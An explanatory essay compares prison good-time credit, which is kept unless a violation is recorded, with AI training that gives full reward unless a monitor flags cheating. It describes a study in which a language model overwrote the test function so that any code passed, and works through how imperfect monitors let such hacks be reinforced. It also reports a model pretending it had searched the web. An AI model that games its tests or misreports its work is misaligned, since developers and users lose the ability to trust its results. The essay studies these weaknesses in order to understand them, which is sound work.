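# Default credit with deductions for detected violations, in prison sentences and in AI reward schemes

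## What it means to credit conduct by default

Default credit is credit or reward given for every period or task in which nobody recorded a violation. Many prisons take days off the sentence, called good time, for prisoners who stay out of trouble, which in practice means having no upheld misconduct report on file. Developers who train AI systems often use a similar scheme, in which the system earns full reward for a finished task unless a monitor, a program that looks for misconduct, raises a flag. In both settings, the authority presumes compliance and makes a deduction from the credit or reward when it learns otherwise.

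Presuming compliance takes little work, because nobody has to inspect conduct before crediting it. But the scheme rewards the absence of a recorded violation, which guarantees compliance only if supervisors catch every violation. The more violations they miss, the more often the scheme credits conduct that broke the rules.

One of the Illinois rates in the 2016 update of *Sentence Credits* (2011), a chart of state rules from the National Conference of State Legislatures, is 4.5 days off per month served for compliance with the rules. Suppose a prisoner credited at this rate gets into a fight on the ninth day of a month. An officer sees it and writes a report, a hearing upholds the report, and the prison takes back three days. On the twentieth day the same prisoner buys a smuggled phone and keeps it hidden. The prisoner ends the month with a credit of 1.5 days, having lost three days for the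 fight and none for the phone. A second prisoner who bought a phone but avoided the fight would get the full 4.5 days, as would a third who broke no rule. Nobody judged that the second prisoner deserved the credit; it stood because no violation was detected. Some systems apply the credit before the prisoner has served any time. *Good Time* (Davis, 1990), a survey of 47 state prison systems, lists applying it on entry as one of the two usual methods.

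In the training case, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, 256 in all, and a program ran every answer against a set of tests. An answer earned a reward of 3.0 for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The problem text named the function that would run the tests, which left a loophole. An answer could define its own function with the same name, replacing the real one, and if the new function did nothing, any code would pass.

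Wong and colleagues used a monitor to counter this loophole. In some runs it was a judge, a second language model that scored each answer for signs of cheating. In others it was a probe, a small classifier that takes the trained model's internal activations as input. In the standard version, a flag deducted 3.0 from the answer's reward, equal to the full correctness reward. An answer that successfully overwrote the tests therefore earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it, the same as an honest, correct solution, and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, the same as an honest attempt that compiled but failed the tests.

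The parallel with prison is inexact, because a prisoner gets credit as long as no violations are on file, whereas a model has to produce something that passes. The training scheme presumes by default that the model passed honestly.

Overwriting the tests is a case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored instead of doing the task. Such flaws are common because the score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests stand in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). In a harmless case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and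 knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

### The four outcomes

Any scheme of this kind sorts conduct by whether the person or model complied and by whether the monitor (or officer) raised a flag. For example, suppose a model gives sixteen answers to a programming problem, of which twelve are honest attempts and four are hacks that overwrite the tests. The monitor reads only half of the answers, six honest ones and two hacks. It correctly flags one hack, misses the other, and wrongly flags one honest answer.

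| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Complied** | Loses credit without having broken a rule (1 answer) | Keeps the credit it is due (11 answers) |
| **Violated** | Loses credit for the violation (1 answer) | **► VIOLATOR KEEPS FULL CREDIT (3 answers)** |

The deduction depends only on the column. The row shows compliance, which the scheme can detect only through the flags. The smuggled phone and the three hacks belong in the marked cell.

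Three hacks escaped deduction for two different reasons. The first is incomplete coverage, the share of conduct that is observed at all. The monitor read eight of the sixteen answers, so coverage was one half, and two hacks were in the answers it didn't read. The second is imperfect recall, also known as the true positive rate, which is the share of observed violations that the monitor detects. It read two hacks and detected one, so recall was also one half. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues make the same distinction for audits of a model's conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*: an auditor needs both a large enough sample and a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in it. Reading more answers would raise coverage without improving recall, and a more sensitive monitor would still miss any hacks in answers it never received.

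Detection probability, the chance that a given violation leads to a deduction, is coverage times recall times the chance that the flag is upheld. In training, the penalty usually follows the flag automatically, so the last factor is 1 and the example gives ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼. In a prison, the officer's report may have to be upheld at a hearing before the prisoner loses any days. If hearings upheld four reports in five, the same coverage and recall would give a detection probability of ½ × ½ × ⅘ = ⅕.

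A false flag is a flag raised on compliant conduct, like the one on an honest answer here. Higher recall brings more false flags, because most monitors produce a score and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but also flags more compliant conduct. Wong and colleagues tested one of their probes at three thresholds on a separate set of labelled answers. The strictest caught 13 percent of the hacks and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the honest answers. The middle one caught 51 percent and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent, and the loosest caught 88 percent and wrongly flagged almost 40 percent. Nobody running such a monitor can empty the marked cell without wrongly flagging many honest answers.

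Fourteen of the sixteen answers have a clean record, meaning one with no flags. The monitor never read eight of them and read the other six without flagging them, but their records look the same. Three of the fourteen are hacks. The alternative to crediting a clean record is verified credit, which goes only to conduct that someone checked and found compliant. In the example, verified credit would give nothing to the eight unread answers, six of which are honest.

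### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, by scoring the results of what it tries. In the setup that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes for language models, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward arrives only when the answer is complete, and every earlier token scores zero, so the score applies to the answer as a whole. If an answer contains forty lines of sincere effort and three lines that disable the tests, one score covers all forty-three.

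A large set of numerical parameters determines the policy, and training adjusts them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes policy-gradient methods, the family generally used for this, as making small changes to the parameters to increase expected reward. At each step, the model writes a batch of answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high scorers more likely and answers like the low scorers less likely. The process then repeats. Wong and colleagues ran 400 such steps in the programming environment, with about a hundred thousand answers per run.

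Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, among the sixteen answers above, six of the twelve honest attempts are correct and the false flag fell on one of those six. The other five correct honest answers and the three undetected hacks each earn 3.5. The six honest failures, the wrongly flagged solution and the hack that the monitor caught each earn 0.5. The average reward is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so every answer has an advantage of either +1 or −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for the four hacks and about −0.17 for the twelve honest attempts.

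*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a compact rule for what happens next. A behaviour found in a fraction π of the answers, with average advantage Ā, changes in log-weight (roughly, the logarithm of how strongly the policy favours it) by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

per batch, where κη is a constant of the training recipe. For the hacks, π is ¼ and Ā is ½, so their log-weight rises by 0.125 κη. For the honest attempts it falls by the same amount. After this batch the policy is slightly more likely to overwrite the tests than before, even though the monitor caught one hack and the penalty cost that answer its whole correctness reward. With no monitor at all the hacks would have averaged +0.77, and with a perfect one −0.77. The monitor in the example weakened the push towards hacking without reversing it. Whether a deduction is enough to reverse it depends on its size as well as its probability.

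This process can make a behaviour more common even if nobody wants it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. That reward tended to score an answer with a creature in it above an answer to the same problem without one, and the mentions became more frequent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates the mechanism in a toy policy, where a trait absent from the reward function becomes more common because it correlates with what the function does reward. Training cannot increase a trait that no answer displays, so a loophole that the model never finds during training stays unused, but one that it finds occasionally can spread if using it raises the reward.

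The penalty is subtracted from the reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which tests a detector of cheating in code, writes the reward as R − λψ. R is 1 if the answer passes the visible tests and 0 if it does not, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how heavily the score weighs. The penalty therefore rises with the monitor's score, without a threshold for flagging an answer. The standard penalty in the experiments of Wong and colleagues is a fixed 3.0, applied only when the score is above a threshold. They also tried screening, which drops a flagged answer from the advantage calculation so that the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Under all three methods, a hack that the monitor scores at zero keeps its full reward.

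### Training and deployment

All of this concerns training, when reward changes the policy itself. During deployment, when people use the finished model, the parameters ordinarily stay fixed, so deductions don't change them. But a record of completed tasks and reported incidents builds up, and it influences the decisions of people who consult it. A company that has run an AI agent for six months without an incident may stop approving each of its steps, or give it access to the payment system.

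The same four outcomes apply in deployment, but the marked cell causes harm differently. An undetected violation in training makes similar violations more likely, whereas one in deployment leaves the model unchanged but adds a clean entry to the record someone will use to decide how much to trust it. Williams and colleagues describe a mild case in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. A user who received the right answer would have had little reason to report anything.

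## How prisons award and withdraw good-time credit

In 1817 New York passed the first American good-time law, which gave prisoners credit for good behaviour, and by the early twentieth century nearly every state had one. Alexander Maconochie, who took charge of the British penal colony on Norfolk Island in the Pacific in 1840, wanted instead to replace fixed terms with a tally of marks that convicts had to earn through work and good conduct. Modern laws draw on both ideas, and a credit's name doesn't reliably show which one it follows.

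Anyone drafting a good-time law has to decide when prisoners get the credit, which violations lose them days, and who determines whether a violation took place. The prison can take all the credit off the sentence on the first day, add it in instalments, or settle the amount near the end. Some systems let prisoners earn back lost days. In some, credit vests, which means it can't be taken away after a certain point. Vesting limits how many days a prisoner can lose for a late violation. If credit vests every year, a prisoner in the ninth year can lose only that year's days and keeps those from the first eight.

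For a person serving ten years at the ordinary rate, four systems work as follows.

| | US federal | Nebraska | Oregon | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time in prison with no deductions** | About 8½ years | About 4 years 8 months | 8 years | 3 years 4 months |
| **When the prisoner gets credit** | Projected in full at the start, awarded yearly | Nearly all at the start | After each review period | Release date set at the start |
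| **What costs days** | Violations of some severity; no progress towards a diploma | Misconduct | Major violations; failing or refusing a programme | Serious violations |
| **Who decides on violations** | A hearing officer | The head of the prison, with the director's approval | A hearing officer | An independent adjudicator, usually a judge |
| **Can lost days come back?** | Sometimes | Yes | Only for saving a life, or if the disciplinary order changes | Some, for later good behaviour |
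| **Vesting** | On release | None for the main credit; at once for a small extra credit | None | None |

### Federal prisons in the United States

Under the U.S. Code, a federal prisoner serving more than a year may receive up to 54 days of credit for each year of the sentence the court imposed. To grant the credit, the Bureau of Prisons, which runs federal prisons, must determine that the prisoner "has displayed exemplary compliance with institutional disciplinary regulations". Taken literally, this is verified credit, because somebody would have to examine a year of conduct and find it exemplary.

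Congress adopted that wording in 1994 for people convicted of violent crimes and extended it to everyone else in 1996. This reversed the default, at least on paper, because the earlier law gave prisoners the 54 days unless the Bureau determined that they had not satisfactorily complied.

The Bureau's practice is closer to the old wording. Under its current regulation, published in *Good Conduct Time Credit Under the First Step Act* (2022), staff first calculate a projected release date assuming the prisoner will get the maximum credit. They revise the date if the credit is reduced, which the regulation allows on only two grounds. The prisoner must have either committed a prohibited act that led to certain disciplinary sanctions or failed to meet a literacy requirement, which is to have a high school diploma or equivalent or be making satisfactory progress towards one. In practice, then, a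 prisoner with nothing adverse in the disciplinary file or the education record counts as having displayed exemplary compliance.

The maximum credit on a ten-year sentence is 54 days for each year, or 540 days, which leaves about eight and a half years to serve. A prisoner who ignores the literacy requirement gets 42 days a year, or 420 days, and leaves four months later. Before the First Step Act of 2018, the Bureau based the credit on time served, so the maximum was roughly 47 days for each year of the sentence, or about 470 days in this example. The change took effect on 19 July 2019, and 3,163 people left federal custody that day after the Bureau recalculated their release dates.

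The Bureau of Prisons sorts prohibited acts into four severity levels, which determine the available sanctions. When a commenter worried that prisoners would lose credit over minor infractions, the Bureau replied that it did not intend this. It also cited a 2020 case in which a prisoner had lost days of credit for slow progress towards a diploma. The court sided with the Bureau and called the prisoner "eligible, but not automatically entitled" to the full amount.

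When federal credit vests depends on the date of the crime. For offences between November 1987 and September 1994, credit vests as soon as the prisoner receives it. For offences from then until late April 1996, it vests each year, but only for prisoners who meet the literacy requirement. Credit awarded under the present rules vests on the day of release. Two prisoners with identical disciplinary records can therefore stand to lose very different amounts of credit at a hearing because one committed the crime a few years earlier.

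### Nebraska

Nebraska comes closest to pure default credit. The Nebraska Revised Statutes require the corrections department to take six months off a prisoner's term for each year, prorated for partial years. The credit applies from the date of sentence, so a prisoner with a ten-year maximum term starts with a discharge date five years away. *Examining the Effects of Nebraska Good Time Laws*, a University of Nebraska at Omaha study, describes the award as automatic.

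A prisoner's conduct affects good time only through deductions. Under the law as set out in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 994* (2026), a bill to extend the credit to parole eligibility dates, the head of a prison can take away or withhold good time with the director's approval, after notifying the prisoner of the misconduct charges. The department writes a programme plan for each prisoner but may not discipline anyone solely for failing to follow it, for example by skipping a course, although the parole board may consider the failure. On parole, however, someone who intentionally ignores the plan can lose up to three months' good time for the year.

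Nebraska also gives a smaller credit, taking another three days off the term at the start of each month. It begins once a prisoner has gone twelve months without being found guilty of a Class I or Class II offence, the more serious kinds, or of more than three Class III offences. Over a ten-year term this comes to about 130 days. The department cannot take these days back, though it can revoke the much larger automatic credit. Only guilty findings count, so a prisoner can still earn the smaller credit after committing a serious offence that went undetected.

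The same officials who remove good time can restore it, but prisoners have had trouble finding out how. In *Restoration of Good Time*, the Nebraska Ombudsman's Office, which investigates complaints against state agencies, reported that it had received complaints about the process every year for several years. It found the policy and practice inconsistent, unclear and unfair in application. The Nebraska Center for Justice Research concluded, however, that prison officials were mostly equitable in their original decisions to take days away.

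### Oregon

Oregon also used to have an automatic credit. The Oregon Legislature's *Early Release Options* lists a statutory reduction of one third for felonies committed before November 1989. For later crimes the state offers earned time, generally up to 20 percent of the sentence and in some cases 30 percent. According to the Oregon Department of Corrections' *Earned Time Credits for Crimes Committed on or after July 1, 2013*, half of the credit depends on conduct and half on following a case plan of work and self-improvement programmes. On a five-year sentence at the 20 percent rate, each half is worth six months.

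Most earned time follows the default form, although its name suggests verified credit. Under the department's *Calculation and Application of Earned Time Credits*, a prisoner meets the conduct requirement by having no finding of major misconduct in the review period. When the period ends, staff check the computer record and apply 0, 10 or 20 percent. They go by the date of the ruling rather than the incident, so a prisoner who fights shortly before the end of one period can lose credit in the next. The programme half works in much the same way, since a prisoner complies by not failing or refusing a required programme.

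The Oregon Department of Corrections has little information about the months that many prisoners spent in a county jail before sentencing, so it assumes good conduct unless the jail sends documents showing that a hearing found otherwise. A single major violation documented this way removes the credit for the whole jail stay. Under *Determination of Earned Time Credits During Final Review Period*, staff also grant full credit in advance for the time after the last review, which they carry out four months before the projected release date. If the prisoner then fails the case plan, staff take back the half of that credit awarded for programmes.

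To take away credit for misconduct, the department's *Retraction of Earned Time Credits* requires either a guilty finding after a formal hearing or the prisoner's waiver of the hearing. It also requires a disciplinary order that directs the loss. Prisoners cannot lose more credit than staff have already applied. Lost credit is much harder to recover in Oregon than in Nebraska. *Restoration of Earned Time Credits* allows recovery only if the prisoner was involved in saving a life or the disciplinary order is formally adjusted, so even years of good behavior do not restore lost days.

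### England and Wales

The English scheme sets a default release date, though this isn't called a credit, and deductions take the form of extra days in prison. Most prisoners serve a standard determinate sentence, a fixed term from which they leave automatically, without a Parole Board decision. Since 1 October 2026, under the Sentencing Act 2026, most people who would have left after 40 or 50 percent of the term leave after a third. A second group, convicted of more serious offences, leaves after half instead of two thirds.

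Under the one-third rate, a person serving a six-year sentence spends two years in prison, two under probation supervision and two on licence without routine supervision, during which they can be returned to prison for breaching conditions, according to the Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* (2026). Only misconduct that reaches an independent adjudicator can delay release. The adjudicator can add up to 84 days for a single incident, twice the old limit, according to the Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026?* (2026). Adding 84 days would lengthen the two years in prison by about 12 percent.

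The government first called this model "earned progression". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, considers it "better understood as release that can be lost through misconduct". Eligible prisoners leave on the set date unless someone proves a serious violation against them. They do not have to show good behaviour or progress towards rehabilitation. While the bill was before Parliament, the UK Government's factsheet *Sentencing Bill* (2025) similarly described release as "conditional on offenders not behaving badly in prison".

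In August 2026, shortly before the scheme began, Andy Burnham's new government excluded people serving sentences for rape, serious child sexual offences and grooming. Later that month it extended the exclusion to manslaughter, causing death by dangerous driving, and causing or allowing the death of a child. These changes cut the number of people due to leave early over nine months from about 6,000 to about 4,500. Those already in prison move to the new release dates in ten groups, starting with those serving the shortest sentences. Three groups had reached their dates by early December. The fourth follows on 8 December and the last on 8 June 2027.

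Added days are an established punishment, and their use was already rising. The Howard League, a penal reform charity that wants to abolish them, published the figures in *Earned regression?*, a November 2025 briefing. Adjudicators imposed 108,366 added days in 2024, almost 297 years of imprisonment and 56 percent more than in 2023. The increase started from a low base because the pandemic had kept prisoners in their cells and interrupted hearings; in 2018 the total was more than 1,000 years. About 61 percent of the days in 2024 were for "unauthorised transactions", which include drug offences and possession of forbidden articles, and 14 percent were for violence. Adult prisoners who received any added days got 20 on average.

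The new model does not limit the total number of added days. The Independent Sentencing Review, whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended that added days should keep nobody in prison past the halfway point of the sentence, but the government left that limit out. The Howard League points out that a prisoner who breaks the rules often enough could stay inside until the sentence runs out and then leave with no probation supervision, although such a prisoner would seem to need it more than most.

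### What it takes to remove days

In the United States, the minimum procedure for taking away good-time credit comes from *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), a challenge by Nebraska prisoners. The Supreme Court reasoned that because Nebraska had created a right to the credit and allowed its loss only for serious misconduct, the state could not remove it without due process. The prison must give the prisoner written notice of the charges at least 24 hours before a hearing, and afterwards a written statement of the evidence and the reasons for the decision. The prisoner may call witnesses and present documents, as long as this does not endanger safety or the prison's other aims. The Court did not grant a right to cross-examine accusers or to have a lawyer, but a prisoner who cannot read, or whose case is complicated, should get help from staff or another prisoner.

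Once the law promises prisoners credit by default, the authority has to justify taking it away. Federal appeals courts have generally not extended this protection to prisoners who lost only an opportunity to earn time off.

*Wolff* left open how strong the evidence has to be, and *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985) set the very low standard of "some evidence". A guard at a Massachusetts prison heard a commotion, found an injured prisoner and saw three others jogging away along an enclosed walkway. No witness identified the attacker, but a disciplinary board found the men guilty, and the two who later sued had each lost 100 days of good time. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence might be called meagre but upheld the decisions. A state or prison agency can require more than this constitutional minimum.

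England's rules require much more. The independent adjudicator is usually a district judge, the prisoner is entitled to legal representation, and guilt must be proved to the criminal standard. The Howard League, which also does legal work for prisoners, reports that in practice most hearings go ahead without a lawyer, staff handle paperwork and camera footage poorly, and adjudicators do not always apply the criminal standard. More than 21,000 independent adjudications had taken place since in-person hearings could resume in August 2022, all of them online. A prisoner can ask for a review of the punishment but can contest the finding of guilt only through judicial review, which is slow and can be expensive.

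A prison that needs only "some evidence" of a violation can take days from people who did nothing, as may have happened to one or more of the men on the walkway. Requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt lets more innocent prisoners keep their days, but also more guilty ones. In calculating the probability of detection, the standard of proof changes the last factor, the chance that a flag is upheld.

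The charity's other main objection concerns race. Black prisoners made up 12 percent of the prison population and received 22 percent of the added days in 2024, while white prisoners made up 72 percent and received 58 percent. These totals don't show how much of the disparity comes from differences in conduct and how much from differences in whom officers choose to report. The Lammy Review, a 2017 inquiry into the treatment of ethnic minorities in the justice system that the Howard League also cites, provides some evidence on this. It found that individual officers brought a disproportionate number of charges against black and mixed-race men, but that panels were less likely to uphold those charges. We would expect this pattern if officers brought more unfounded charges against them. If so, hearings corrected some of those errors, so it matters how well hearings work.

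### Credit for completing programmes

Many American states also give prisoners credit for specific activities. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Good Time and Earned Time Policies for People in State Prisons* (2020) distinguishes good time from "earned time", which prisoners gain by taking part in or completing productive activities. Kentucky gives 90 days for a high school diploma. California gives two days for each day a prisoner works as a firefighter, and in Oklahoma county jail inmates can get three days off for donating a pint of blood.

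The First Step Act created the federal version and also changed the good-time calculation, and people often confuse the two kinds of credit. When a commenter on the 2022 regulation did so, the Bureau of Prisons explained that prisoners earn and use them differently. Eligible prisoners earn First Step Act credits by successfully taking part in programmes meant to reduce reoffending, or in other approved activities. The basic rate is ten days for every thirty days of participation, rising to fifteen for prisoners who keep a low risk score. The credits let prisoners move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. The Bureau projects the maximum good-time balance on a prisoner's first day, and that balance can only fall, whereas the balance of First Step Act credits starts at zero.

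Credit for completing a course is easier to verify because the course leaves evidence such as a register, an examination or a certificate, but that evidence doesn't show how the prisoner behaves outside the course. A prisoner with a hidden phone could earn 90 days' credit in Kentucky for finishing a diploma and still have the phone. Verifying everyday conduct would take something more like Colorado's rule. Prisoners there get 10 or 12 days a month, but someone has to produce proof each month that each prisoner has made consistent progress in areas such as work, group living and counselling.

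### The practical case for default credit

The UK Government made this choice largely because English prisons were short of space. Adult men's prisons were about 97 percent full, and without the early releases the system would have run out of places by November 2026. A new prison takes seven years on average to build and open, and the government expected demand to exceed supply by 9,500 places in early 2028 if nothing changed. It also argued that fixed release points would be more consistent and easier for victims and the public to understand, and that doubling the added days would give the prison rules more force.

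The Institute for Government accepts that ministers may have wanted release to be earned, but concludes that a genuine earned-release system would be unworkable and unfair at present. The vast majority of eligible prisoners have to leave early if the policy is to free enough places. A test would therefore either free too few places or be passed by nearly everyone, in which case release would hardly be earned. The system would also be unfair because prisoners have very little access to the work and education they would need to earn release. Inspectors' ratings support this point, since they judged purposeful activity poor or not sufficiently good in three quarters of the prisons they surveyed, according to the Howard League.

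Oregon has faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A state audit, quoted in the Oregon Anti-Crime Alliance's *$25 million in savings for early release of prisoners*, found that staff had given earned time to inmates who "never entered a program but remained on a waitlist". The alliance, an advocacy group, wants this to stop, arguing that "performance counts". That argument is reasonable if the credit is meant to reward finishing a programme. But prisoners on the waiting list cannot control the number of places, and withholding the credit would keep them in prison longer because the state had not provided enough.

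Default credit also takes little work to administer. Oregon's staff can settle a review by reading a computer record, and the Bureau of Prisons can calculate a release date on the first day and leave it alone unless a hearing or the education record changes it. Knowing the date in advance makes it easier to arrange housing, medical care and a probation officer in time for release.

Critics reply that automatic reductions mislead the public about sentences. The Oregon Anti-Crime Alliance argues that victims expect five years when a judge says five years, and that a credit nearly everybody receives turns this into four. The group also disputes the audit's estimate that earned time saved Oregon at least $25 million in 2009. That estimate did not subtract the cost of crimes that people committed after leaving early.

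A shortage of prison places is also a reason to limit deductions, because each added day keeps a bed occupied. The days added in England in 2024 were equivalent to filling about 297 beds for a year. When a government releases people early because its prisons are full, the days that adjudicators add for rule-breaking use up some of the space this frees.

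## What a clean record shows about actual conduct

A prisoner who finishes a month with a clean record may have kept the rules, or may have broken one without it being recorded. The violation may have happened where no officer was watching, as with a phone hidden in a cell that nobody searched. An officer may have seen it without recognising it, perhaps taking the collection of a drug debt for an ordinary conversation, or may have recognised it and decided not to write it up. Where the record holds only guilty findings, it can also omit a violation that was written up but dismissed at the hearing.

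A violation that an officer misses looks the same in the file as one the officer ignores, but the two have different remedies. More patrols and better training would help officers notice violations but would do little about an officer who sees one and lets it go.

### How much a clean record should raise confidence

Suppose that prisoners break a rule on 200 of 1,000 days and comply on the other 800, and that officers never write up a compliant prisoner. If the detection probability is 10 percent, 20 of the violations lead to a deduction and 180 do not. That leaves 980 clean days, meaning days without a deduction, and prisoners complied on 800 of them, or about 82 percent. Someone who hadn't seen the record would estimate 80 percent. If the detection probability is 90 percent, only 20 violations go undetected, and prisoners complied on 800 of the 820 clean days, or about 98 percent.

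Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form. Let v be the share of periods with a violation, q the detection probability and f the false-flag rate, meaning the share of compliant periods that end up with a flag on the record. A share (1−v)(1−f) of all periods are compliant and clean, and a share v(1−q) contain a violation and are also clean. The chance that a clean period was compliant is therefore

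P(compliant | no flag) = (1−v)(1−f) / [(1−v)(1−f) + v(1−q)]

A clean record multiplies the odds of compliance by (1−f)/(1−q). In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to about 4.4 to 1 if q is 10 percent, or to 40 to 1 if q is 90 percent. If q equals f, violators and compliant people are equally likely to be flagged, so a clean record doesn't change the odds.

The share of clean days that were compliant can also be high almost entirely because violations are rare. If prisoners break rules on only 2 percent of days and the detection probability is 10 percent, about 98 percent of clean days were compliant, but so were 98 percent of all days.

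False flags matter more for AI monitors. The table applies the formula to Wong and colleagues' figures for one probe at three thresholds, assuming that the probe reads every answer and that one answer in five is a hack.

| Threshold | Hacks caught (q) | Honest answers flagged (f) | Chance that an unflagged answer is honest | Chance that a flagged answer is a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 13% | 0.8% | 82% | 80% |
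| Middle | 51% | 9.6% | 88% | 57% |
| Loosest | 88% | almost 40% | 95% | about 35% |

At the strictest threshold, a flag is good evidence of a hack, but the absence of a flag barely changes the estimated 80 percent chance that an answer is honest. At the loosest threshold, an unflagged answer is probably honest, but most flags are wrong.

### How many violations prison records miss

Researchers can't calculate the detection probability from the record alone, because missed violations leave no entry. They estimate it by asking prisoners what they did, or what others did to them, and comparing the answers with the files. Steiner and Wooldredge (2014), in *Comparing Self-Report to Official Measures of Inmate Misconduct*, did this for assaults, thefts and drug offences in 46 prisons in Ohio and Kentucky, and found that the records understated the total. They note that surveys also contain errors,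 because some groups of prisoners remember poorly or hold things back.

Dutch data are especially useful because they link each prisoner's answers to their disciplinary file. For *Examining Prisoner Misconduct* (2019), Bosma, van Ginneken and colleagues surveyed prisoners in all 28 Dutch prisons in early 2017. They asked whether the prisoners had done any of seven things in the previous two months, such as threatening a member of staff, hitting another prisoner, stealing, or possessing contraband. For 4,427 prisoners, the researchers could check the disciplinary reports for the same two months. Of these prisoners, 25 percent admitted misconduct and 18 percent had a report.

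| | No report on file | Report on file |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted nothing** | 2,978 | 357 |
| **Admitted misconduct** | 663 | 429 |

Of the 3,641 prisoners with clean records, 82 percent admitted nothing, compared with 75 percent of the whole sample. If all the answers were true, q would be 39 percent and f about 11 percent, and a clean record would raise the probability that a prisoner had complied by seven percentage points.

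Some of the answers were probably false. Of the prisoners with a report, 357 (45 percent) admitted nothing. Officers may have reported some of them wrongly, but others presumably forgot or lied. If prisoners left out conduct the prison already knew about, some with clean records probably left out violations too, so 82 percent is more likely too high than too low. The survey also missed anyone in segregation that week, and about a fifth of the prisoners approached declined to take part.

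The gap between admitted and reported misconduct depends heavily on the type. Prisons had a contraband report for 49 percent of the people who admitted having contraband. They had a matching report for about 13 percent of those who admitted violence, 9 percent of those who admitted shouting or threats, and 8 percent of those who admitted theft or damage. Counting only people without a contraband report raises the share who admitted no contraband from 86 to 92 percent. For shouting and threats, the same step raises the share from 83 to 84 percent, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence of good conduct.

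Poole and Regoli (1980), in *Race, Institutional Rule Breaking, and Disciplinary Response*, found a much wider gap in a medium-security men's prison in the American South. They asked 182 prisoners how often in the past month they had committed each of seven violations the prison classed as major, including gambling, fighting, refusing an order and being out of their assigned area. Almost 92 percent admitted at least one, but only 16.5 percent had a write-up for that month. So at least nine in ten of the men with clean records had admitted a major violation. On average, the men admitted about 15 violations and received 0.24 write-ups, or roughly one write-up for every 60 violations.

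That ratio is a rough guide. Some men gave suspiciously round numbers, so the researchers capped each answer at nine, and some write-ups may have been for rules that weren't on the list. The study also covers just one prison, nearly 50 years ago. Still, unless the men exaggerated enormously, a prisoner with a clean month there had probably broken at least one rule.

*The Dark Figure of Prison Violence* (Butler, Frost and colleagues, 2024) shows roughly where violent incidents drop out of the official record. The researchers worked with seven state prison systems and interviewed 289 men who had been involved in a documented violent incident in 2021. In the six states with results so far, the men said staff never learned of 83 percent of their violent incidents with other prisoners. Staff did not write up 47 percent of the incidents they knew about. In one state, the researchers also followed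 official reports of fights and assaults through the disciplinary process, and 48 percent ended without a guilty finding against anyone involved.

The detection probability is about 5 percent, found by multiplying what remains at each stage (0.17 × 0.53 × 0.52). In the earlier example, that would raise confidence in a clean day from 80 percent to 81. The product combines figures from different samples, and the interviews asked men to remember their whole time in prison. Men picked for a documented fight may also have had more undocumented ones than most prisoners. But even if the true figure were three times as high, a clean day would raise confidence only to about 82 percent.

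Surveys of victims produce the most striking numbers, but they also need the most careful reading. Braga, De Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *How Dark are Dark Figures?*, checked the files of 219 men in a Portuguese prison and found that 3.2 percent had a record of being victimised by another prisoner in the past year. Of the 108 who agreed to answer a questionnaire, 78.5 percent said it had happened to them. Much of that gap arises because the questionnaire covered rumours and lies as well as violence. The gap is smaller, but still large, when similar acts are compared. The files recorded theft from one of the 219 men, while 33 of the 108 reported it. The files recorded physical violence against 2.7 percent, while 20 percent of respondents said another prisoner had slapped them and 16 percent said another prisoner had punched them or beaten them up.

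The Portuguese questionnaires were anonymous, so nobody could match a man's answers to his file. Half of the men declined to take part, and those with more to report may have been more willing to answer. More fundamentally, the survey counted victims rather than violators, so thirty-three thefts could be the work of thirty-three thieves or of two. The survey can't show whether any particular prisoner's clean record is accurate, but it does show that many violations in that prison never went on anyone's record.

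### Officer discretion and uneven enforcement

How many violations officers miss depends on who is watching and whom they watch, so some prisoners' records are less complete than others.

Poole and Regoli point out that no guard enforces every rule all the time. Supervisors judge guards by how well they control their prisoners. That takes some cooperation from the prisoners, which guards can get by overlooking minor violations. Bosma and colleagues describe the same unspoken bargain, in which staff ignore some contraband in return for a quiet unit. A clean record may therefore mean that a prisoner is on good terms with the guards.

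Haggerty and Bucerius (2021), in *Picking battles*, interviewed 131 officers in four prisons in western Canada about how they decide whether to enforce rules. Before applying a rule, officers considered how prisoners, colleagues and supervisors would interpret it, and they had ways of justifying letting violations go. The researchers call official violation statistics "highly discretionary organizational accomplishments". *Prisoner Behavior, Staff Response*, which analysed disciplinary records from a maximum-security prison in Indiana, similarly concluded that such records are a more reliable guide to staff decisions than to prisoners' behaviour. Prisons still use them to measure behaviour. Light (1990), in *Measurement Error in Official Statistics*, lists officer discretion, differing definitions and patchy detection among the sources of error in data used in deciding who gets good time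 and parole.

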